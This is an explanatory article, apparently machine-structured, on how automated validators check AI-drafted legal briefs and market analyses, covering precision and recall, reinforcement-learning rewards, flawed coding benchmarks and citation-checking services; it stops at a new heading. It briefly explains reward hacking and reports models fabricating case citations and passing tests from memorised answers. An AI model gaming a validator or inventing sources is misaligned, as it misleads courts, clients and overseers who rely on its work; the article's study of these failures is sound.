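# Machine-checkable verification of legal drafting and market analysis: what automated validators can and cannot catch

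## What a machine check is and how it is used

A validator is an automated procedure that takes a piece of work, often along with its sources, and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Spelling checkers and the tests that programmers run on their code are validators. Developers now also build them for legal briefs, contracts and market reports drafted by language models. A programmer can run a program and look at the output, but a brief has its effect on a judge weeks later, and a market forecast for 2030 cannot be checked until 2030. Validators for such documents therefore test parts or signs of good work, such as whether a cited case exists or whether the figures in a table add up.

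Some validators are deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules or a database lookup. They always give the same result for the same input, even if a rule is badly written and the result is wrong. Others are model judges, which are language models that a developer prompts to assess the work. A model judge can handle questions that no one knows how to write as a rule, but its verdict may change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, a test of AI-written software, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) preferred deterministic tests for correctness and model judges for softer qualities such as readability. They also combined the two in a tool that has a language model adjust a test to fit the names a programmer chose, then runs the adjusted test as usual.

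### False acceptance, false rejection, recall and precision

A false acceptance occurs when a validator passes work that is wrong. A false rejection occurs when it flags or fails work that is right. (Lu and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false positive". People who study error detection often use the same phrase for a false alarm, which is the opposite mistake, so the plainer names are safer.)

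Two ratios describe how often a validator makes these mistakes. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 citations, 10 of them wrong, and a validator flags 12 citations, including 8 of the wrong ones. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%. It made two false acceptances and four false rejections. A validator that flagged all 100 citations would have perfect recall but a precision of only 10%, so judging a validator requires both ratios.

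Precision also depends on how common errors are in the work being checked. If the same validator, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, checks 100 citations of which only one is wrong, it will on average catch 0.8 real errors and raise about four false alarms, so its precision drops to around 15%.

Published figures often give recall or precision but not both. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well model judges find errors in policy evaluation papers. The first "reasoning" models caught around 30% of the errors, and by February 2026 the best models caught five in six. In July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall on the benchmark's single-error pool. However, the paper measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching rate of false alarms for the 99% figure.

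### Gate, feedback and reward

Developers put validators to three uses, and the same error costs something different in each.

A validator can act as a gate before release. A law firm's software might hold back a brief until every citation passes, or send the citations that fail to a lawyer. A false acceptance lets a mistake reach the court, while a false rejection takes someone a few minutes to resolve. A firm that is more concerned about filing mistakes than losing time will set the validator to flag more citations and accept low precision.

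When a validator is used to guide revision, its result goes back to the model that wrote the draft, the model rewrites, and the check runs again. A specific message ("these words do not appear on the cited page") helps more than a bare fail. False rejections do more damage in this setup, because the model may "correct" a sentence that was right. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad draft will pass. If a validator wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts, and a model submits ten bad drafts in a row with independent chances of acceptance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A system that retries until it passes therefore offers much weaker assurance than a single check with the same 5% error rate.

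A validator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a training program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones likelier. One common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. For each task, the program samples a group of answers, scores them and compares each score with the group's average: A = (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's reward, m the group's mean reward and s the standard deviation. Answers with a positive A become likelier and answers with a negative A less likely. If two drafts out of eight pass, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing draft gets +1.73 and each failing draft −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A draft's quality affects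 the formula only through r, so a draft that the validator wrongly accepts is reinforced as strongly as one that deserves to pass. This makes reward hacking possible, where a model raises its reward without doing better work.

### Why cheap checking matters so much

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that training on automatically checkable rewards had become a major new stage in building language models that year (quoted in Willison 2025). Much of the reason is the cost of grading. Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if a person has to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. A test suite or a database lookup removes that limit.

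In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the observation into a general thesis. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to verify. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

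- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond a plain pass or fail.

Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) also quoted. He argued that AI progress on a task depends on how far the AI can "practice" it, which requires that it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. In a part of the essay that MarketNews reposted, he wrote that AI improves rapidly at such tasks but lags in creative and strategic work and in work that combines real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Much of legal drafting and market analysis falls into the second group.

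The thesis is plausible, but Wei's main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, that most of these are easy to check, and that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. With so few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, the pattern cannot show that checkability made the difference. The argument from cost and number of attempts is stronger.

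Wei also describes work that can take longer to check than to produce, such as an essay in which every statement must be verified. Reviewing a brief or a market report is similar. His remedy is to do some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does nearly the same for a program. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that rule-based validators apply to a surprisingly narrow range of tasks, and replaced them with a model judge that compares each answer with a reference answer, which serves as the key. A judge with 7 billion parameters was enough to train a model of the same size to outperform one ten times larger by 8.6%. But someone still had to supply the reference answers. A database of decided cases can serve as an answer key for whether a citation exists, but no one has such a key for whether the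 lawyer chose the right argument.

### Code tests make mistakes too

Software is the standard example of checkable work, so its mixed record gives some idea of the best results to expect from document validators.

For about two years, AI developers measured models' coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the program still works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers screened the problems, with three reviewing each one, to remove vague descriptions and unfair tests.

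OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. For example, one description reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

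OpenAI audited 138 problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if every unaudited problem is sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

Passes were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included a reference to such a parameter from the project's later history. Its training data had contained material about the answer, so passing the test could reflect memory rather than skill.

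OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and withdrew the recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tests were so shallow that incomplete fixes passed, while others were too strict. In one task, the description called for a single space but the hidden test required two. AI agents working under a human researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks flawed, and five experienced developers judged 249 flawed. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, so whether a test is fair is partly a matter of opinion.

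Even a sound test checks only what a program does when it runs, and the people who maintain software care about more than that. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The adjustment matters because they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some of the rejected AI-written changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the result measures the gap between tests and reviewers better than it measures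 what AI can do now. The tests rarely rejected valid fixes in METR's sample. For 27 problems, maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid fix for only one. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but the sample is small.

FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, is meant to close this gap by grading whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing tests and a rubric (a weighted list of criteria). Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails one scores zero. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model had to route all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so both versions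 pass a test of its output. The maintainer's criteria block the change because, if someone later altered where the function sends its text, the remaining lines would still go to the error output.

The October edition, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), added more blockers and put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The best model in its launch results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, against 54.6% on the previous edition. The original human changes needed work too. Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted in 80% of the tasks, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the project's own code. A validator that uses accepted human work as its answer key inherits the mistakes in that work, and lawyers' old briefs probably contain at least as many mistakes as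 programmers' old code.

### Two invented sentences

A reader can ask many separate questions about a document, and running a validator usually answers one or two of them. Two invented sentences illustrate this, each with a list of questions ordered from matters of record to matters of judgement.

The first sentence comes from an imaginary legal brief:

> An employer that waits four months to investigate a harassment complaint "has not acted promptly in any sense of the word." *Marlow v. Dunmore Freight Co.*, 999 F.4th 101, 107 (9th Cir. 2024).

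The case, the quotation and the page are made up. In the citation, 999 is the volume number in a series of US federal appeals court decisions, 101 is the page where the decision begins, and 107 is the pinpoint citation, the page that is supposed to support the statement. "9th Cir." is the abbreviation for the court.

- Does a decision exist at that volume and page?
- Do the name, court and year belong to that decision?
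- Do the quoted words appear in it, and on page 107?
- Are they the court's own words, or a dissenting judge's, or a summary of what one party argued?
- Does the passage support the sentence? The court may have been discussing a longer delay, or a different kind of complaint.
- Is the decision still good law? Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, warn that a case can closely match a legal question in its wording and yet be irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it.
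- Does it bind the court that will read the brief?
- Do other decisions point the other way, and does the brief deal with them?
- Is this the right argument for this client? Koenecke and colleagues observe that the quality of legal work is hard to evaluate even afterwards, since the best available advice does not guarantee a result.

The second sentence comes from an imaginary market report: "the market was $4.0 billion in 2025 and will grow 12% a year to about $7.0 billion in 2030".

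- Do the three figures agree with one another?
- Do they agree with the tables and charts elsewhere in the report?
- Does a source exist for the $4.0 billion, and does it give that figure for 2025?
- Does the source define the market in the same way, with the same products, countries and currency?
- Did somebody measure the $4.0 billion, or estimate it?
- Where does the 12% come from, and does the evidence behind it apply to the next five years?
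- Will the market in fact be worth about $7.0 billion in 2030?
- Is this the right forecast to give a reader who has to decide whether to invest, and should it be a single number at all?

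## Does the cited source exist, and does it contain the quoted words?

The first questions listed for *Marlow v. Dunmore Freight Co.*, the invented case above, are about matters of record. A program with a large enough collection of court decisions can answer most of them, so citation checking is the part of legal review most like running tests on code. The check has several steps, and passing each one establishes something different.

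### A citation lookup, step by step

The US nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a service that lets other programs check citations against it. A program sends a block of text, up to about 50 pages. The service extracts the citations with a tool named Eyecite, which recognises the abbreviations for reporters (published series of court decisions). It then looks for each volume, reporter and page among about 18.1 million citations and returns a code:

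- 200 means that the citation matches a decision in the database.
- 404 means that the reporter is real but the database has no match for that volume and page.
- 400 means that the text looks like a citation but names an unknown reporter, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- 300 means that the citation matches more than one decision. "1 H. 150" could refer to reporters from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of the three have a case there.

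*Marlow* would get a 404, because F.4th is a real series but has no volume 999.

A 200 proves only that some decision has that citation. The service matches the volume, reporter and page, so the program that called it still has to compare the case name, court and year with the record that comes back. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". A decision does exist at 995 F.2d 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

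The service also ignores statutes, journal articles and short forms such as "id.", which refer back to an earlier citation, so a brief that cites an invented law could pass. A database of court decisions about AI-invented material, kept by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, includes a Canadian case in which a lawyer relied on a nonexistent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act".

To check a quotation, the program fetches the text of the decision and searches it for the quoted words. It has to skip anything in square brackets and allow for ellipses, since lawyers use these to mark changes and omissions. An exact search can catch alterations that a reader would miss. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (2026) describes a brief that quoted an appeals court as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party" when the court had written "of the deponent".

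A match proves that the quoted words appear in the document, but they may not be the court's own. Another brief described in the same article said that an appeals court had "squarely held" that "100% healed" policies break disability law. The words "100% healed" do appear in the decision, but only in the plaintiff's request to return to work. Someone has to read the passage to check whose words they are and whether the passage supports the brief's argument.

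To check a pinpoint citation, a validator needs a copy of the decision that shows where each printed page begins. Free copies often lack these page breaks because the page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions.

### Whether the decision is still good law

A decision stays in the database after a higher court reverses it or a later court overrules it, so a lookup cannot show whether it is still good law. To find out, lawyers use a citator, which lists later decisions that cite the case and labels how each one treated it. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Thomson Reuters.

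These services often disagree. Legal Tech Monitor reports a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, of 357 pairs of citing and cited cases that Shepard's, KeyCite or a third citator, BCite, had labelled as negative treatment. All three labelled the treatment negative in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Hellyer also judged the labels himself, counting both missed treatments and wrong descriptions as failures, and found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

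Every pair in the sample had at least one negative label, so these rates do not apply to the many citations that nobody has criticised. They still show that a clean result from one citator is weak evidence in a contested area of law.

The legal software company Filevine released a citator of a different design in 2026. A lawyer highlights a passage, and the software searches for later decisions that cite the case and for decisions with similar reasoning. It can therefore find conflicts between decisions that do not cite each other, which a search of citations alone would miss. But Filevine's product manager told Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on a different point. The chief executive thought that highlighting the whole decision would probably solve the problem, but the company had not tested this.

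As of November 2026, Free Law Project was still building its free alternative, a citator it was testing on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer experts (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). It had started with the narrower problem of whether AI can tell when one Supreme Court decision overrules another, using about 1,000 decisions, including 149 known to be overruled (Free Law Project, 2025). Better models have not removed the need for a citator. Hicks cites new research from the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

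### How often AI invents cases

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT invents case citations. They took filings that courts had criticised for citing invented cases, worked out prompts that could have produced those filings, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to a different case.

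About 25% of the citations produced by early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a reader had more to check and was less likely to recognise a fake. These rates exclude false quotations and misdescribed cases, so the full error rate is higher. However, none of the models is from 2026, and lawyers can buy better models than the free defaults.

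The most widely quoted count of real incidents comes from Charlotin's database. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it roughly tripled in under ten months.

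The database includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It is a good record of how courts respond. Many entries are warnings, and Vaquill counts professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Some entries may not involve AI. Charlotin notes that in *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the court later accepted a technical audit that pointed to human error.

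The database cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers and litigants filed AI-assisted documents or how many fakes went unnoticed. The growth in cases could come from wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opponents, or both. Trackers also differ in which cases they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 for the UK in October 2026 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

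The same problem affects figures on the types of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Invented cases are the easiest to notice, since a judge who looks for one finds nothing, so the other two types are probably more common than these figures suggest.

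### How well AI agents find the errors

Liu and colleagues also built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts for testing citation checkers. They sorted citation errors into five types:

- a non-existent citation, where no such case exists;
- a case name mismatch, where the name and the citation belong to different cases;
- an incorrect pinpoint citation, where the case is right but the page is wrong;
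- a verbatim misquote, where the exact words do not appear in the case;
- content misrepresentation, where a real case does not support the statement.

Of the 1,300 texts, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. To make a misquote, for example, they had a language model swap one or two words for synonyms. The other 300 texts are summaries of real cases, written by language models for an earlier study. The researchers checked each summary against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The full set contains 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them have an error.

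They then tested models as agents, which choose their own searches and decide when to stop. The agent keeps a written list of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, marks each as correct, invented or pending, and updates the list after every action. Its eight actions include looking up a citation, opening a decision, searching within it and searching the web. The researchers instructed it to pick whichever action should reduce its uncertainty most, and it has to finish within 30 steps. They also tested Anthropic's Claude Code, a commercial agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code used its own way of choosing actions and had access to the same database.

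On the 390 texts reserved for testing, GPT-5 had the highest recall, 84.4%, but its precision was 40.8%, so about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code had lower recall, 62.8%, but higher precision, 76.1%. A court clerk who wants to miss as little as possible would prefer GPT-5. Claude Code would be safer in a system that automatically rewrites whatever it flags, because the system would change less text that was already correct.

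Recall depended heavily on the type of error:

| Type of error | Number in the full set | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Incorrect pinpoint citation | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Content misrepresentation | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

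Claude Code found 93.5% of the non-existent citations, 83.8% of the name mismatches and 71.7% of the misquotes.

The low scores for page numbers are due more to the database than to the models. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page marks or no usable text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported in an earlier account of the project, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, and attributed this to missing page numbers. The later figure of 52.8% has a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

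The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate the agents' ability. The researchers invented the reporter names in these citations, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", and a lookup rejects an unknown reporter. Invented cases in real filings can be more convincing. A brief in Filevine's tests cited "Renschler v. Yosh, 909 F. Supp. 2d 1197", which uses the name of a real reporter.

Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, since about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, far more than in a typical brief. Long briefs are another difficulty. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test texts, often after repeating a search that had already failed, even though half of the excerpts contain no more than two case citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

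Even so, the agent found more than ten slips in the original briefs, which predated AI drafting and which people had already checked. One slip gave a case's volume number as 216 instead of 276.

### Real cases that the database lacks

The 404 code means the service could not find the citation. The case may still be real, because many US decisions never appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers cite them by a number that Westlaw or LexisNexis assigned, such as "2006 WL 644442". Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from the appeal briefs, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%.

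The 390 test texts included 132 of these missing citations, all genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it checked other sources, where it confirmed 40 of the 132. It left 33 undecided.

Gaps in a case database can make a checker flag more real citations than fake ones. Suppose a set of AI-written briefs contains 1,000 citations, of which 66 are fake (the GPT-5.1 rate) and 934 are real. If the database lacks 10% of the real cases, a checker that treats every missing case as fake will catch all 66 fakes but also flag 93 real cases, for a precision of about 42%. If it wrongly flags only a quarter of the missing real cases, as GPT-5 did, precision rises to about 74%. A good checker therefore needs a "could not verify" result as well as pass and fail.

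Someone then has to check the unverified citations, which usually requires a subscription. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a person without Westlaw who finds one fake in an opponent's brief will suspect the Westlaw-only citations too, but cannot tell which are real. The problem is smaller in Canada because the free public database CanLII covers the country's courts almost completely from 2001 onwards. However, CanLII did not let automated agents search it as of Liu and colleagues' earlier account.

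Finding the same citation in another document is weaker evidence than finding the decision itself. GPT-5 sometimes confirmed a missing case because a court document cited it, but court documents now contain invented cases too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order citing a nonexistent appeals court decision. A law clerk had drafted the order with AI. In October 2026 the appeals court sent the case to a different judge. A judge in Oklahoma has also admitted that one of his rulings cited two fictitious cases.

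Publishers of court decisions have to decide how to present the fake citations that some decisions contain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) covers this problem. In a note at the start of one decision in Charlotin's database, the editor states that some of the decision's citations do not exist and reports removing any links to them.

Coverage is not a problem when the checker has the whole source. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise the legal issues in about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. A rule-based program then listed every legal reference in each summary and its judgment, converted both lists to standard identifiers, and deleted from the summary any reference missing from the judgment. The program therefore found every remaining reference in the judgment, though the model may still have attached some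 to the wrong issue.

### Asking a model to check its own work

A lookup brings in evidence from outside the model. A model that rereads a draft without access to sources can check it only against its training, and if it wrote the draft, the same training produced the mistakes.

In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Ave. LLC*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The judge found that 14 of the 60 cases the brief cited did not exist. A lookup would have returned no match, or the wrong case, for each of the 14. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer cited more invented cases in two later filings, including his response to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his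 client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the fakes.

Liu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a model can do from memory. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors in the test texts without any searches and 84.4% as an agent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B found 31.5% and 65.0%.

Language models are much better at noticing a bad citation than at correcting it from memory. LegalCiteBench, a test built from 1,000 US court decisions, gives models no database to consult. According to a summary by the computing company Phala, the best score was 75.59 out of 100 for detecting citation errors but only 6.80 for supplying the right citation. A model that correctly rejects a citation may therefore replace it with another fake.

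*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a draft with Claude. After a law clerk spotted false quotations in it, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

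Deleting the bad citations doesn't solve the problem either. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers removed the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up. The edited brief might well have passed a citation lookup, since a lookup can't check a sentence that has no citation.

A check made before the last edit will miss any errors that edit introduces. Lawyers at a Maryland firm told a judge that they had found their cases in Westlaw, but that an AI tool they then used to edit the briefs had introduced errors into the quotations. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* reports that the firm has stopped using the tool on documents with case citations.

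Letting the model search a legal database as it writes reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such research tools. The citations and quotations in the finished text still need a separate lookup.

### Commercial citation checkers

Several companies now sell citation checkers. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that may not exist. Clearbrief displays the source next to the sentence that cites it, so a lawyer can compare the two. Filevine's brief checker lists each citation with the statement it is meant to support and what the software found in the decision. Charlotin has also built a checker, PelAIkan, but he cannot guarantee that it will make no mistakes, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times.

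A LawNext journalist tried one of these products, LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, in June 2025. The tool uses a language model to extract citations, then looks them up in CourtListener and accepts any case name at least 80% similar to the one on record. It caught every fake citation in the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made AI-invented citations famous. It also caught the fakes the journalist added to an old brief of his own.

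CiteCheck AI also rejected some real citations. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) reports that the tool gave cases with only a Westlaw number the same message as the invented ones. It rejected another real case because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", which made the two full case names only 71.7% similar. The journalist was happy to accept these false alarms. Two documents are too few to estimate recall or precision, and the product may have changed since.

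Filevine tested its own checker on a larger sample. It ran the software on briefs from 68 federal cases in which a judge had identified citations by lawyers that AI might have invented. Of 2,073 citations, the software verified 61.8% and flagged 38.2% for a lawyer to review, about 12 per case. It rated 8.4% of all the citations as severe problems. The company reports in an unpublished paper that the checker found the same defects the courts had found.

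That result is encouraging for recall, at least for errors that a judge had noticed. But we can learn little about precision from it, because the court orders can't be used to check the hundreds of other flags. The sample also had no briefs known to be clean, and every document in it received at least one flag.

Clearbrief's founder, Jackie Schafer, told The Daily Record that lawyers should use deterministic tools because software that only follows rules cannot make up text. Such tools cannot add new fabrications to a brief, but one with a fixed 80% threshold for matching names will reject the same correctly cited case every time if the match scores below 80%.

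## Does the source support the claim?

A real case, correctly cited, may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. One brief in Filevine's tests cited *Knight v. Baptist Hospital of Miami* for the point that punishing similar employees differently is evidence that an employer's stated reason is a pretext. Legal Tech Monitor reports that the court reasoned the other way because it found that the employees were not in similar positions. The brief also quoted a sentence that does not appear in the decision, which a text search would have caught. If the lawyer had paraphrased instead, neither a citation lookup nor a text search would have found a problem.

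Such errors are common among the incidents that reach the courts. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated decisions and seven misrepresented ones. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of the database's 2,203 cases involve a real authority cited for a point it does not support.

### What counts as support

A source supports a claim when its content gives a reader a sound legal reason to accept the claim as worded. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use an appeal deadline to show that a source can exist and be on topic without supporting the claim. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A "yes" that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) relies on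 a real rule, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the cited rule does not support the answer for this person.

Many automated checkers test for entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. Legal support can be looser, since lawyers often rely on a decision about slightly different facts. It can also be stricter, since a dissenting opinion may state a claim word for word, and so entail it, without establishing it as law.

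Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels in place of a simple yes or no:

- direct support, where the source states the claim and its conditions hold in this case;
- inferential support, where the claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference;
- partial support, where the source backs only a narrower claim, as in the 30-day example;
- contradiction;
- no address, where the source covers the topic but is silent on the claim;
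- out of scope, where the source comes from the wrong place, period or stage of a case;
- unsettled, where valid authorities conflict or none controls.

They tried the labels on 42 pairs of claims and sources, taken from 18 answers they had written themselves. The trial showed that people can apply the labels, but not how often AI systems fail. A validator that returns only pass or fail has to count partial support as one or the other, and its designer's choice will change its error rates.

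### Analogy, passing remarks and signals

Lawyers can disagree about whether a case supports a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where it does so because they are similar. It names deciding when two cases are "the same" or "similar" as one of the main philosophical problems in the field. A program that checks whether a case supports a claim needs some way to decide this.

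Whether a passage supports a claim also depends on its legal status. Suppose the court in *Marlow*, the invented case about a slow investigation, ruled that the employer's nine-month wait was too long, and added that four months would have been too long as well. The ruling on nine months is the holding, which lower courts must follow. The remark about four months is a dictum, a comment that wasn't needed to decide the case, and later courts may ignore it. A brief could fairly cite the remark, but not as a binding rule.

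US lawyers tell the reader how strong the support is with short words called signals. Miller (2026), in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a guide from Georgetown Law, describes how the standard US citation manual defines them:

- No signal means that the source directly supports the claim.
- "See" means that the source does not state the claim, but a reader who checks it will clearly see that it supports the claim.
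- "Cf." means that the source supports a different but analogous claim. Miller's example is a decision that a broken arm is a serious medical need, cited for the claim that a broken leg is one.
- "But see" means that the source clearly, though indirectly, supports the opposite claim.

Citing the broken-arm decision is proper after "cf." but misleading with no signal. A validator that ignores signals will therefore flag some proper citations and pass some misleading ones. For example, it may flag a "but see" citation for contradicting the text, even though the writer used that signal to disclose a contrary authority.

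Courts sometimes attach great weight to these words. Robbins (1999), in *Semiotics, Analogical Legal Reasoning, and the Cf. Citation*, discusses *Lambrix v. Singletary*, in which a prisoner challenged his death sentence under a later Supreme Court ruling. He could use that ruling only if earlier cases had already dictated its result. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority that ruled against him, pointed out that the later ruling had cited a single case for its central conclusion and introduced it with "cf.", which marks support by analogy or dictum. Robbins thinks the cited case arguably gave more support than the signal implied.

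The definition of "see" has also changed. Robbins notes that in the manual's 1958 edition it meant that the claim was inferred from the source, while in the 1996 edition it meant that the source supported the claim directly. A later edition restored the older rule, but an article from the State Bar of Arizona suggests that lawyers who put "see" before every citation probably learned the 1996 version and never noticed the change.

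### Verma's test

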